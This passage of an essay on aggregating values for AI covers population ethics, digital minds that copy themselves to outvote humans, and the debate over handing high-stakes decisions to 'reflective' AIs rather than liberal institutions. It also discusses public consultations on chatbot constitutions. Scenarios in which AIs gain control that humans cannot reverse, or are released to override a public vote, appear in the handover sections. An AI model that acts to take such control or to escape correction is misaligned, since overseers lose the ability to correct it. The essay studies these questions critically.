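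Suppose 100 animals would exist under either A or B, and each animal's life scores −5 under A and 1 under B, where 0 means that satisfaction and frustration balance. The table adds the animals' scores to the people's totals, again leaving out the indifferent people.

| View | A: nature as it is | B: nature without suffering | C: no nature spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | −10 | 501 | 10 |
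| Strict person-affecting view | 490 | 401 | 10 |
| Asymmetric view | −10 | 401 | 10 |

The strict person-affecting view favours A, and the others favour B. If the suffering could not be engineered out, the total and asymmetric views would favour C. Creating 1,000 animals instead of 100 would raise B's total to 1,401 on the total view but leave it at 401 on the asymmetric view.

The zero point now matters too, because the animals don't exist under every option. If we raise each animal's score by 1 under A and B, A's total rises from −10 to 90 and exceeds C's. Harsanyi's gambles don't determine the zero point, because they compare outcomes for someone who exists in all of them.

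The strict person-affecting view is hard to accept because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it implies that we have no moral reason to reduce the effects of climate change on future generations. A milder version gives existing beings extra weight. In this example, B wins as long as each new animal has at least 15% of the weight of an existing person, so B can win even with a strong bias towards existing beings.

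Deep democracy lets whoever has a vote decide who is counted. If most voters hold a strict person-affecting view, future beings will count only where voters happen to care about them. Baum warns that this could be an extreme injustice, because future generations may vastly outnumber us.

### Changing who is counted

Having to choose who is counted also gives people a reason to manipulate that choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks for ways to do this, as a friendly hacker looks for weaknesses in a computer system. Designers can grant standing only to their allies, measure values with loaded questions, or group voters to favour one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander. Outsiders can hack the system or trick its designers.

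People can also change who is counted by changing the population instead of the rules. In the worst case Baum describes, one country spends its resources on AI research and another on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the killers' values. A utilitarian AI that adds up the preferences of the living has the same weakness if it starts operating after the killing.

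Baum thinks past killings have already biased any such system, and that an AI that counts only the survivors rewards the people who did the killing. Without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, many more Indigenous people would be alive today, and they tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhuman beings and future generations.

Governments have also used forced sterilisation to keep some groups small. If AI systems have standing, copying software may be the easiest way to change the population.

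Baum counts ethics teaching as manipulation in his broad sense, but thinks it usually improves people's values. Under a rule that counts all living adults equally, however, there is no basis for saying that killing some of them is wrong, because the dead no longer have standing. Designers therefore need a moral standard that doesn't come from society's combined values. Baum suggests a hybrid in which an AI mainly maximises the total quality of experience and follows society's values where doing so would reduce that total only slightly. That would protect the minority from murder, but the designers would have to specify part of the AI's values, which deep democracy was supposed to avoid.

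### Copies and very strong preferences

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have stronger claims on resources than any human has. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than any human can. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to it.

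There are many ways to create such beings. Digital minds could need fewer resources than we do, think thousands of times faster, or feel pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitable AI could be conscious, but they point out that a machine might have preferences in a functional sense even if it isn't conscious.

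They also list rapid reproduction as one way to create super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one being that outweighs us with many beings that together outweigh us. The difference matters here because the two cases affect a vote differently. Suppose the dissenter in the worked choice is a digital mind that can make exact copies of itself.

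| Minds with the dissenter's preferences | Majority vote | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 11 | A | B |
| 50 | C | B |
| 393 | C | C |

Copies affect the sum much sooner than they affect a majority vote, where they change nothing until there are 50 of them. They then outvote the nature-lovers and can impose their favourite, C. Whoever can afford the most computers could win any election this way.

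A single mind with very strong preferences has the opposite effect. If it scores C at 500 and everything else at 0, C has the highest sum, but in an election the mind has only one vote. Relative utilitarianism would also limit its influence by rescaling everyone's scores. But Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind, and that rescaling ignores emotion and other signs of how much someone cares. Powerful beings might also refuse to cooperate on terms that ignored their power. Weighting by bargaining power would solve that problem, but it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and does little for the vulnerable.

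Preferences can also be very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. On the total view, creating a trillion such minds would add a trillion satisfied preferences. Requiring preferences to be enlightened may not help, because the mind might still want fourteen stars after learning everything. We could exclude preferences that seem pointless, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that someone could build minds that want love, knowledge and friendship, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources. On the person-affecting view, we have no duty to create these minds, but we have to count them once they exist.

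A digital mind gains less influence by copying itself under trade than under voting or adding up preferences, because the copies have to share the original's wealth. But copies that own nothing get only what they can earn, and if people keep making digital minds, competition could push wages down to the cost of running a computer. Shulman and Bostrom warn that humans might not be able to live on those wages.

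### Proxies, limits and divided votes

The usual remedy for beings who can't vote is to have a proxy vote for them. Baum compares this to a person who misses a meeting and asks a trusted colleague to cast their vote, but animals and future people can't choose their proxy, so somebody else has to. The proxy's estimates can also decide the result. If votes are weighted by stakes, the 15 animals and the dissenter outvote the nature-lovers by 99 to 98. If the proxies put each animal's gain from B at 5.9 points instead of 6, the nature-lovers win by 98 to 97.5. Both sides therefore have a reason to dispute who appoints the proxies. A utilitarian has to make the same estimates, so this isn't a reason to prefer the sum.

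Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind could be required to share its vote with any copies it makes. Fifty dissenters would then have a fiftieth of a vote each, and A would win by 49 to 1 as before. This removes the reason to make copies just to win elections. But the copies may come to want different things, and each would still have only a fiftieth of a vote. Someone could also try to avoid the rule by making each new mind slightly different.

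Dividing the original's credits among its copies works less well under quadratic voting, because a group can buy more votes than one individual with the same number of credits. To keep 100 copies to the 10 votes that the original could buy with 100 credits, we would have to give them a single credit to share.

A utilitarian can't easily divide a being's weight among its copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. By that principle, if 50 copies suffer equally, their suffering counts 50 times as much as one copy's. They mention some doubt about whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and a utilitarian who took the second view could count the original and the copy once.

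Another remedy is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect we would restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child. If we would accept such rules for ourselves, similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. On the total view, though, it counts against the limits that they prevent lives that might have been very good.

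Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, defend democracy for the far future but think that AI voters that are cheap to create could break it. They would consider denying votes to AIs built to obey a particular person, since these would only duplicate that person's vote. For AIs with preferences of their own, they suggest capping their combined share of the vote, limiting their reproduction, or requiring new AIs to have randomly varied political views or basic liberal values. Many of these rules would probably need to be in a constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

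A cap on AIs' combined share of the vote would stop them from outvoting humans, but AI makers would still compete for that share. Suppose AIs have 30% of the vote, and one company makes nine-tenths of them and gives them all the company's views. The company then controls 27% of the vote and needs only about a third of the human voters for a majority. Giving AIs randomly varied views would deal with this better, because nobody could gain votes for their own side by making more AIs. But someone would have to choose the range of views, and that choice would shape the electorate.

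Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny AIs the vote just because they would win, and compares this with the white minority's exclusion of the black majority in apartheid South Africa. The comparison is much stronger if AIs have well-being. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether they do, and say the best rule depends partly on the answer.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It may also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because future wealth could be enormous. A strict utilitarian would still give the last 0.01% to the digital minds, so something other than utilitarianism would have to protect the humans' share. The compromise fits John's hope of a place for every value much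 better than it fits a utilitarian sum.

To make the compromise last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it. They recognise that designing minds to consent may be wrong, in the way that many people think it would be wrong to engineer a child's beliefs. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and that a well-designed mind needn't feel any inner conflict. I think this defends how the minds are treated better than it defends relying on their votes. The same method could produce a majority for almost any constitution, so their support would be poor evidence that the compromise was fair.

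## Rule by reflective AIs or by liberal institutions

People who can design minds to approve of almost any constitution might also be able to design minds wise enough to write a good one. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), the writer known as Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should try to design such minds and then let them make most high-stakes decisions. In August, Goldstein and Salib recommended instead that markets and elected governments keep running society, even after people have settled other galaxies.

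John wanted a process that responds to everyone's values and also leads to a very good future. Bentham's Bulldog would give up some of that responsiveness to get a better future. Goldstein and Salib would keep liberal institutions even if those institutions achieved only a tenth of what is physically possible, as long as no alternative would achieve more.

### The argument for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to become much better decision-makers than people. Evolution gave humans limited compassion and honesty, whereas developers can try to give an AI as much as they like. Superintelligent AIs would also be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide up space without wasting most of it in a scramble. They could respond to threats that develop faster than people can think.

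Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result, not merely obedient or well-mannered ones. Nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. An AI that preserved the values of the 21st century might be as bad as one that had preserved those of ancient Egypt. Our neglect of wild-animal suffering may be one such mistake, since most people have never considered whether it matters.

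Before handing power to AIs, we would need strong evidence that they have no hidden aims. They would have to be good at philosophy, willing to go on revising their values, and consistent enough to change their minds only for good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog admits that current models aren't coherent enough, but suspects that a more coherent Claude would make better decisions than most presidents. The handover could be gradual. If digital minds received economic and political rights, they might come to make nearly all decisions simply because there were so many of them, much as each generation takes over from the last.

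If there are moral truths, the AIs should find them and act on them. If there aren't, the AIs should act like a parliament whose seats match the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose 50% of people would end up wanting the greatest total welfare, 30% would hold a person-affecting view, and 20% would hold a critical-level view, on which an extra happy life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Each group would get the same share of the seats as its share of the population.

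This parliament resembles coherent extrapolated volition and comes fairly close to what John wanted. But it is used only if there is no moral truth. If the total view is true, its supporters get everything, however many people disagree.

### Guesses about how much is at stake

Bentham's Bulldog compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, someone directs resources by the right values. In a compromise world, resources serve a compromise among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody directs resources by any particular moral view, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world, which would make an unguided world worth less than 1% of an optimal one.

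No data or model supports these figures, but there is an argument for expecting large losses. On the total view, 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 each are better than 10 lives with a welfare of 50 each, by 1,000 to 500. A critical-level view with the level set at 5 subtracts 5 from each life's welfare, so the larger group scores −4,000 and the smaller one 450. A future that is ideal on one view can therefore be terrible on the other. As for unguided worlds, Bentham's Bulldog points out that people rarely act on moral conclusions they find inconvenient; many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

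The guesses matter because they determine how reliable an AI has to be before we should trust it. Let the best future be worth 1, a future run by humans $v$, and a failed handover $f$. Handing over has the higher expected value if the chance of reaching the best future is greater than

$$\frac{v-f}{1-f}.$$

| Value of a future run by humans | Chance needed if failure is worth 0 | Chance needed if failure is worth −1 |
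|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 72.5% |

If humans would achieve only 1% of what is possible, and a failed handover would produce nothing of value, a 2% chance of success is enough to justify handing over power. If failure could fill the universe with suffering, the AI has to be more likely to succeed than to fail. Bentham's Bulldog would wait until we have solved alignment, the problem of getting AIs to have the aims we intend, unless the alternative is worse. But anyone who believes human rule wastes 99% of the future will be tempted to settle for weak evidence that the problem is solved.

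### Losing the vote

The obvious objection to rule by reflective AIs is that most people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge would exclude far more beings than handing power to AIs would. Humans could also keep the solar system and run it as they liked, while the AIs used the rest of the universe. We already accept limits on voting. Children can't vote, nobody asks the public which cancer treatments to develop, and voters leave most decisions to representatives.

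The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) concerns systems in which voters regularly elect officials who have wide discretion between elections. It argues that equality gives us reasons to prefer such a system to an oligarchy or a monarchy, but that the officials' discretion is itself hard to reconcile with equality. A handover to AIs would keep that discretion and might end the elections. Children are also governed without a vote, but they get one when they grow up.

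Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a handover to AIs might benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a vote, if AIs are more likely than humans to care about digital minds and there could be a quadrillion such minds for every human. This assumes that the AIs would treat those minds well, which is the main point in dispute.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks the essay as an example of how utilitarians in and around AI companies might endanger humanity. In one of its scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians who think the vote is a disastrous mistake release AIs that can overturn it. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose this, and would leave people a large share of resources, but does ask AI companies to build reflective AIs in advance, so that any later handover goes to them. A few developers would then have shaped the future before anyone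 voted. *Suicidal Compassion* has a similar problem, since it recommends that AIs follow "Eigenism", a theory that no electorate chose and that says we should care more about those we are more closely connected to.

### Five arguments for democracy

Goldstein and Salib start from the standard arguments for markets and democracy, and ask whether advanced AI and space settlement would undermine them.

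Goldstein and Salib think markets would still be useful even if an AI could process all the world's economic data. Much of what a planner needs to know is in people's heads, and people reveal it, or perhaps even work it out, only when they choose between goods at different prices. In a market without failures such as monopoly or pollution, nobody can become better off unless someone else becomes worse off, so an AI planner couldn't improve the outcome for everyone. But one person could own nearly everything in such a market, so they rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth and correct market failures.

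The first of their five arguments for democracy is that it combines what many people know. They expect this to matter less in future, because technology may make individual predictions very accurate. Here they concede something to Bentham's Bulldog, whose case depends on AIs knowing more than crowds.

Goldstein and Salib's second argument concerns public goods, such as scientific knowledge, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has 100 units to spend in a country of 1,000 people. A dictator who needs five supporters can give each of them 20 units. An elected leader who needs 501 can give each only about 0.2. If the same 100 units could instead fund research worth 1 unit to each person, the dictator does better by bribing supporters and the elected leader by funding the research. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why this should change in the far future.

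Democracy also makes promises credible. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich could withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is much harder to reverse. This argument would fail if surveillance or armies of AIs made revolt impossible. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and that AIs with their own goals might not stay loyal to a ruler.

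Their other two arguments are that elections let people correct mistakes and that democracy helps people who disagree to compromise. They think both may become more important because there will be more ways for things to go wrong, rulers may live much longer, and humans, enhanced humans and AIs may want very different things.

### Would a wiser ruler do better?

Voters can correct a mistake without knowing the best policy, by noticing that things are going badly and voting the government out. So a ruler that makes fewer mistakes than an elected government can still do more damage if nobody can remove it.

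Suppose a human government gets one major decision in five wrong, and voters reverse each mistake after ten years. On average, each decision leads to 0.2 × 10 = 2 years of bad policy. Now suppose an AI gets one decision in 50 wrong, but its mistakes last 1,000 years because nobody can overrule it. Its average is 20 years. If people could reverse the AI's mistakes after 50 years, the average would fall to one year, and the AI would be the better ruler. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this argument and suggests that an early handover should include a legal way for humans to take back control. That protection works only if the AIs respect it, since by then they would also control the legal system.

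Elections, however, correct only the mistakes that voters notice and care about. If voters miss a tenth of the human government's mistakes in the example, and those also last 1,000 years, the average rises to about 22 years, slightly worse than for the AI that nobody can overrule. This could happen in the worked choice, where a majority chooses A (nature as it is) by 49 to 1 and the suffering falls on wild animals. The nature-lovers get what they wanted, so at the next election they have no reason to think that anything has gone wrong. Goldstein and Salib hope that public argument will improve people's values over time, but their case doesn't depend on this. They say that markets can promote welfare even when everyone is selfish, which is a poor defence if those who suffer have no money and no vote.

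Wisdom may help less with compromise. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find a "reasonable compromise" if there is no moral truth, but the seats in a parliament don't determine how its members should bargain. In the worked choice, adding up scores gives A on every planet, while Nash's rule, measured from a score of 0, gives B (nature without suffering) on a tenth of them. The AIs would have to pick a rule, and if there is no moral truth, there may be no correct one to discover. If people reached the compromise themselves, they would at least know what they had agreed to.

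Compromise through markets has limits too. Forethought worried that groups which value every extra unit of resources equally would have little to gain from trade. Goldstein and Salib answer that such groups can still specialise. One might develop faster spacecraft while the other develops better computers, and both would then reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts those galaxies out of range. Such trade would give everyone more resources, but it would not necessarily increase anyone's share. If the people with the best values own 1% of resources, they will still own 1% after everyone's resources double.

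### Results or an equal say

This disagreement reflects an older one in political philosophy about whether democracy has any value apart from its results. Richard Arneson thinks it doesn't. In his view, we can judge political decisions by an independent standard of justice, and democracy is justified only if it meets that standard better than the alternatives. According to *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, a summary of his 2004 paper, he argues that people differ greatly in political skill and in how much effort they put into working out what is just, so an equal say needs a practical justification, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing their power. If reflective AIs governed better and were less corrupt, Arneson's argument would support rule by them.

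Thomas Christiano argues that an equal say matters in itself. A just society gives equal importance to everyone's interests, but people disagree about what that requires, and each tends to favour their own point of view. If one group imposes its judgement, even with good intentions, the others can't see that they are being treated as equals, whereas everyone can see that they have an equal vote. A defender of AI rule might answer that an AI needn't favour its own interests, but its subjects would still have to trust that it didn't, especially if they couldn't follow its reasoning.

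David Estlund cares about results and thinks democracy has to do better than chance, but he denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule. On his view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept, and they will disagree about who the experts are. He adds that a group of experts may share biases that nobody has identified. AIs that learn from much the same text may also share such biases.

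*Democratic Collective Decision Making* also rejects Arneson's view, arguing that democracy is an intrinsically just procedure. It also defends democracy on practical grounds, because markets and property tend to produce unjust inequalities of power that the community needs a way to correct. Goldstein and Salib would agree with the practical argument, but they don't rely on democracy being intrinsically just, because they defend liberalism as the system with the highest expected social welfare. In that respect they are closer to Arneson than to Christiano, and a sufficiently impressive AI could in principle change their minds.

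Schmidt and Barrett report John Halstead's argument that nearly all major theories of democracy accept that its intrinsic value is outweighed when the moral stakes are very high. Decisions about the whole future always have very high stakes, so Bentham's Bulldog can use this argument. But it only supports choosing whichever procedure gives better results, without showing which one does. Schmidt and Barrett also warn that a government that declared a permanent emergency should alarm anyone who cares about the long term, because it might lock in bad values.

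Even if the AIs did get better results, it wouldn't follow that anyone had a duty to obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether a way of making decisions is justified from whether people must obey it, and someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If nobody had a duty to obey the AIs, they would have to persuade or force people to comply.

The equal-say view doesn't exclude AIs altogether. If digital minds are persons, Christiano's argument seems to support giving them votes. Bentham's Bulldog treats this as one way to hand over power, but losing an election to other citizens is very different from having no election. Goldstein and Salib would also bring AIs into markets and perhaps the electorate, with limits to stop anyone from winning by making copies.

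### Decisions that people may want to make themselves

The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to the utilitarian approach that he thinks many AI scientists take for granted. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell for treating the right action as whatever best satisfies human preferences. He complains partly that preferences can be cruel or misinformed. Harsanyi tried to address these problems by counting only informed preferences and excluding malicious ones. Tasioulas adds that people's preferences may be adaptations to oppression.

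Tasioulas makes two further objections that apply equally to rule by wise AIs. One is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale settles every conflict between them. Teaching might suit you better than surgery without being the best career for you. If A and B in the worked choice are incommensurable, no amount of intelligence will reveal which is better, and Tasioulas thinks we have good reason to leave such choices to people, who express and develop their characters by making them. This objection doesn't apply to options that are plainly worse than others, such as spreading factory farms across the galaxy.

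His other objection is that we care about how decisions are made as well as what they are. Patients may not mind whether a machine or a doctor diagnoses their cancer, as long as the diagnosis is right. But when a robot judge sends someone to prison, something is lost even if the sentence is fair, because the judge isn't a fellow citizen and can't answer for the decision as a person can. Bentham's Bulldog compares choosing the future to choosing cancer treatments. Tasioulas would probably say choosing the future is more like sentencing someone, since it concerns what people owe one another.

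Tasioulas also thinks that taking part in self-government is essential to civic dignity. A government could make everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but people who passively receive happiness miss much of a good life. He was writing mainly about systems with limited abilities, and he didn't weigh participation against the welfare of trillions of digital minds. Not everyone values participation as much as he does, either. He cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI, so an electorate might vote for a handover. Someone who believes in an equal say could accept that vote, but would want the next electorate to be able to reverse it.

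### Postponing the choice

Perhaps nobody needs to choose the final values yet. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), proposes aiming for an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost adventurers who may not know where they should end up, but know that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill contrasts this with two alternatives. Utopians try to build their idea of a perfect society, which usually appalls their descendants. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, but he thinks this won't tell us what to prioritize when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that we can become wiser. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe,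 open options, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

MacAskill and Toby Ord developed an earlier version of the idea, called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. Liberal societies grow, and growth transforms them. At 3% a year, an economy becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. A government that wanted two centuries of calm reflection might have to stop that growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If reflection only means the debate free societies already have, Goldstein and Salib don't see what its supporters are adding.

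A middle position is for governments to allow growth on Earth and forbid only irreversible steps, such as claiming other galaxies. Liberal states already forbid private nuclear weapons. But a country that broke the ban and launched first might gain an enormous advantage, so somebody would have to enforce the ban everywhere for centuries. It is hard to see how they could do that without the kind of concentrated power that liberals fear.

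Goldstein and Salib's criticism of viatopia concerns a more formal definition, on which a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum. Liberal institutions would be certain to create one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of 10%, but only the coup could create a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option follows from MacAskill's view. He could choose the option with the higher expected value and treat viatopia as a description of a good position, not a goal that overrides expected value. The example shows that the definition needs this addition, but it doesn't show that viatopia is illiberal.

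A more serious tension is that MacAskill's list calls for the structures of a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, while Goldstein and Salib value democracy because it lets people overturn almost anything. Countries usually solve the same problem in their constitutions by making a few rules hard to change and leaving the rest to ordinary politics.

AI could also make the long reflection much shorter. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does millions of years of thinking in an hour and then announces what we should do. If its conclusions horrify most people, we can force everyone to obey, which is illiberal, or let the AI argue its case like anyone else. They suspect it might not persuade many people. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same prediction but draws the opposite conclusion, that AIs should decide because most people would probably ignore them if they said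 wild-animal suffering was a huge problem.

### Evidence that could change their minds

Bentham's Bulldog says that giving people a veto over wiser AIs would be like letting an amateur veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. We know Carlsen is better because he wins games, but ethics has no comparable measure of skill. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. Their judgment would be some evidence of skill, but philosophers disagree about the questions the AIs are supposed to settle.

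Another suggestion is to hand over power only when leading AIs from different companies agree on a plan. If three AIs each have a 10% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. So it would be useful to train AIs on different material and with different starting values, and see whether they reach the same moral conclusions. If they still disagreed as much as they did at the start, Bentham's Bulldog would have less reason to expect them to find the truth.

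We also need to know which arguments change an AI's values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose testing AIs with evolutionary debunking arguments, which say that evolution gave us moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they are true. Accepting these arguments would mean drastically changing human values. Dale and Saad think that an AI that becomes misaligned in response is probably vulnerable to other failures. This is awkward for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs that are safe to trust but will also abandon ordinary values for a good enough reason. A reflective ruler must be able to change its mind, but an AI that gave in to every clever argument would be dangerous, so researchers would have to show that it can tell good arguments from merely clever ones.

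Goldstein and Salib doubt that any institution will become dominant enough to permanently lock in its own values, because none in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance over the world. They should become less confident if a company or government seemed about to achieve such dominance with AI, and elections and courts failed to stop it.

Goldstein and Salib also disagree with the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that states funded by taxes on AI profits may stop caring what their citizens want, as some oil states have. They reply that those states own the oil and need few people to extract it, whereas private citizens could own the AIs and refuse to pay taxes. They cite Norway as a democracy that stayed responsive despite its oil wealth. Their reply depends on who ends up owning the AIs, so it would be evidence against their reply if AI replaced most workers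 and voters demanded redistribution but didn't get it.

The historical record gives them some support. Schmidt and Barrett mention one systematic attempt to measure how well governments serve future generations, which found that more democratic countries did considerably better. But this is only a correlation, and it compares democracies with human autocracies, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a wise AI.

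Some of the most useful evidence might come from ordinary people who take advice from AIs. If they often changed how they voted or spent their money after hearing good arguments about animals or digital minds, Bentham's Bulldog would have less reason to bypass them. If they agreed with the arguments but voted and spent as before, Goldstein and Salib would have to explain how voters will correct mistakes that harm only others.

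## Public consultations on how AI systems should behave

Researchers have already asked members of the public what values a chatbot should have. These consultations are small, but they show what happens when researchers try to collect many people's values and give them to an AI, as John proposes.

### Voting on a constitution

Anthropic uses a constitution, a list of written principles, to train its models. A language model compares possible answers using the principles, and the new model learns from these comparisons which answers to give. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let the public write such a list.

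The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. Most had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants proposed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates and anything they judged offensive, unclear or irrelevant, the researchers had 275 statements left.

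To choose among these statements, software sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did. Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 845 people support it and its score is 0.57. A statement that 80% of each group agree with has 800 supporters, but its score is 0.64, so it ranks higher.

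The researchers added the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which corresponds to roughly 85% agreement in each group.

Like Nash's product, this score favours options that neither side dislikes. But it multiplies groups' agreement rates rather than individuals' gains, so it gives little protection to someone whose views are rare in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which accurately describes how it treats such a person.

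If the people in the worked choice voted this way, B (nature without suffering) would probably win. The nature-lovers would presumably agree with B whether they score it at 8 or 9.9, and so would the dissenter. If the indifferent people are left out, B gets a perfect score in both cases, while A (nature as it is) loses the dissenter's vote. The method finds the compromise but doesn't measure how much the nature-lovers lose by it, and that loss is why A has the higher utilitarian sum when they score B at 8. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give more weight to statements people cared about more, or ask what the AI should do when principles conflict.

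They then trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well at language and maths.

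The public's model was slightly worse at matching Americans' own answers to opinion polls, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to take sides more often, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. What people want a chatbot to say is therefore a poor guide to their own beliefs.

### Judging which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to this kind of voting in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They say the statements with the broadest support are often vague, such as one telling the AI to choose the response with "the most good qualities". They also think that averaging people's values, or picking the most popular ones, ignores what people learn during their lives and selects values of average wisdom rather than the wisest ones.

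Their alternative starts with an interview. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked how a chatbot should respond to one of three questions. One involved a Christian girl considering an abortion, another involved a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, asked each participant what they would pay attention to in such a situation and why it mattered to them. If someone began with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives.

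The interview produced a "values card", a short list of what the person attends to when they act on a value. For the girl considering an abortion, one person might look for ways to help her decide for herself, while another might look for older people in her life who could advise her. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about characters who moved from one participant's value to another's, and other participants judged whether the character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

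To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. It passes credit along the arrows. Suppose ten people judge that honesty with tact is wiser than blunt honesty, and three judge that helping someone reach their own understanding is wiser still. Honesty with tact wins a count of direct votes by ten to three, but PageRank passes its credit on to the third value, which wins. In the study, a value called "Informed Autonomy", from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This is only one example, but it suggests that a process open to everyone can sometimes find expertise without choosing experts in advance.

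This consultation comes closest of the three to asking for enlightened preferences. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if someone who learns to live by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one. In the worked example, the lone dissenter's concern for wild animals could win if most of the others judged that someone who came to share it had grown wiser.

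But the median participant spent only 15 minutes on the whole process, which isn't much time for reflection. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilful writer could probably do the same for the opposite change, so people may have been judging the story as much as the value. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that the model's biases could affect the results.

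About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't win. The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work, so no one experienced the effects of using it.

### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI's consultation was more closely connected to a product. The company's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which influenced some changes but didn't yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a larger effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third were in the United States, and all could read English.

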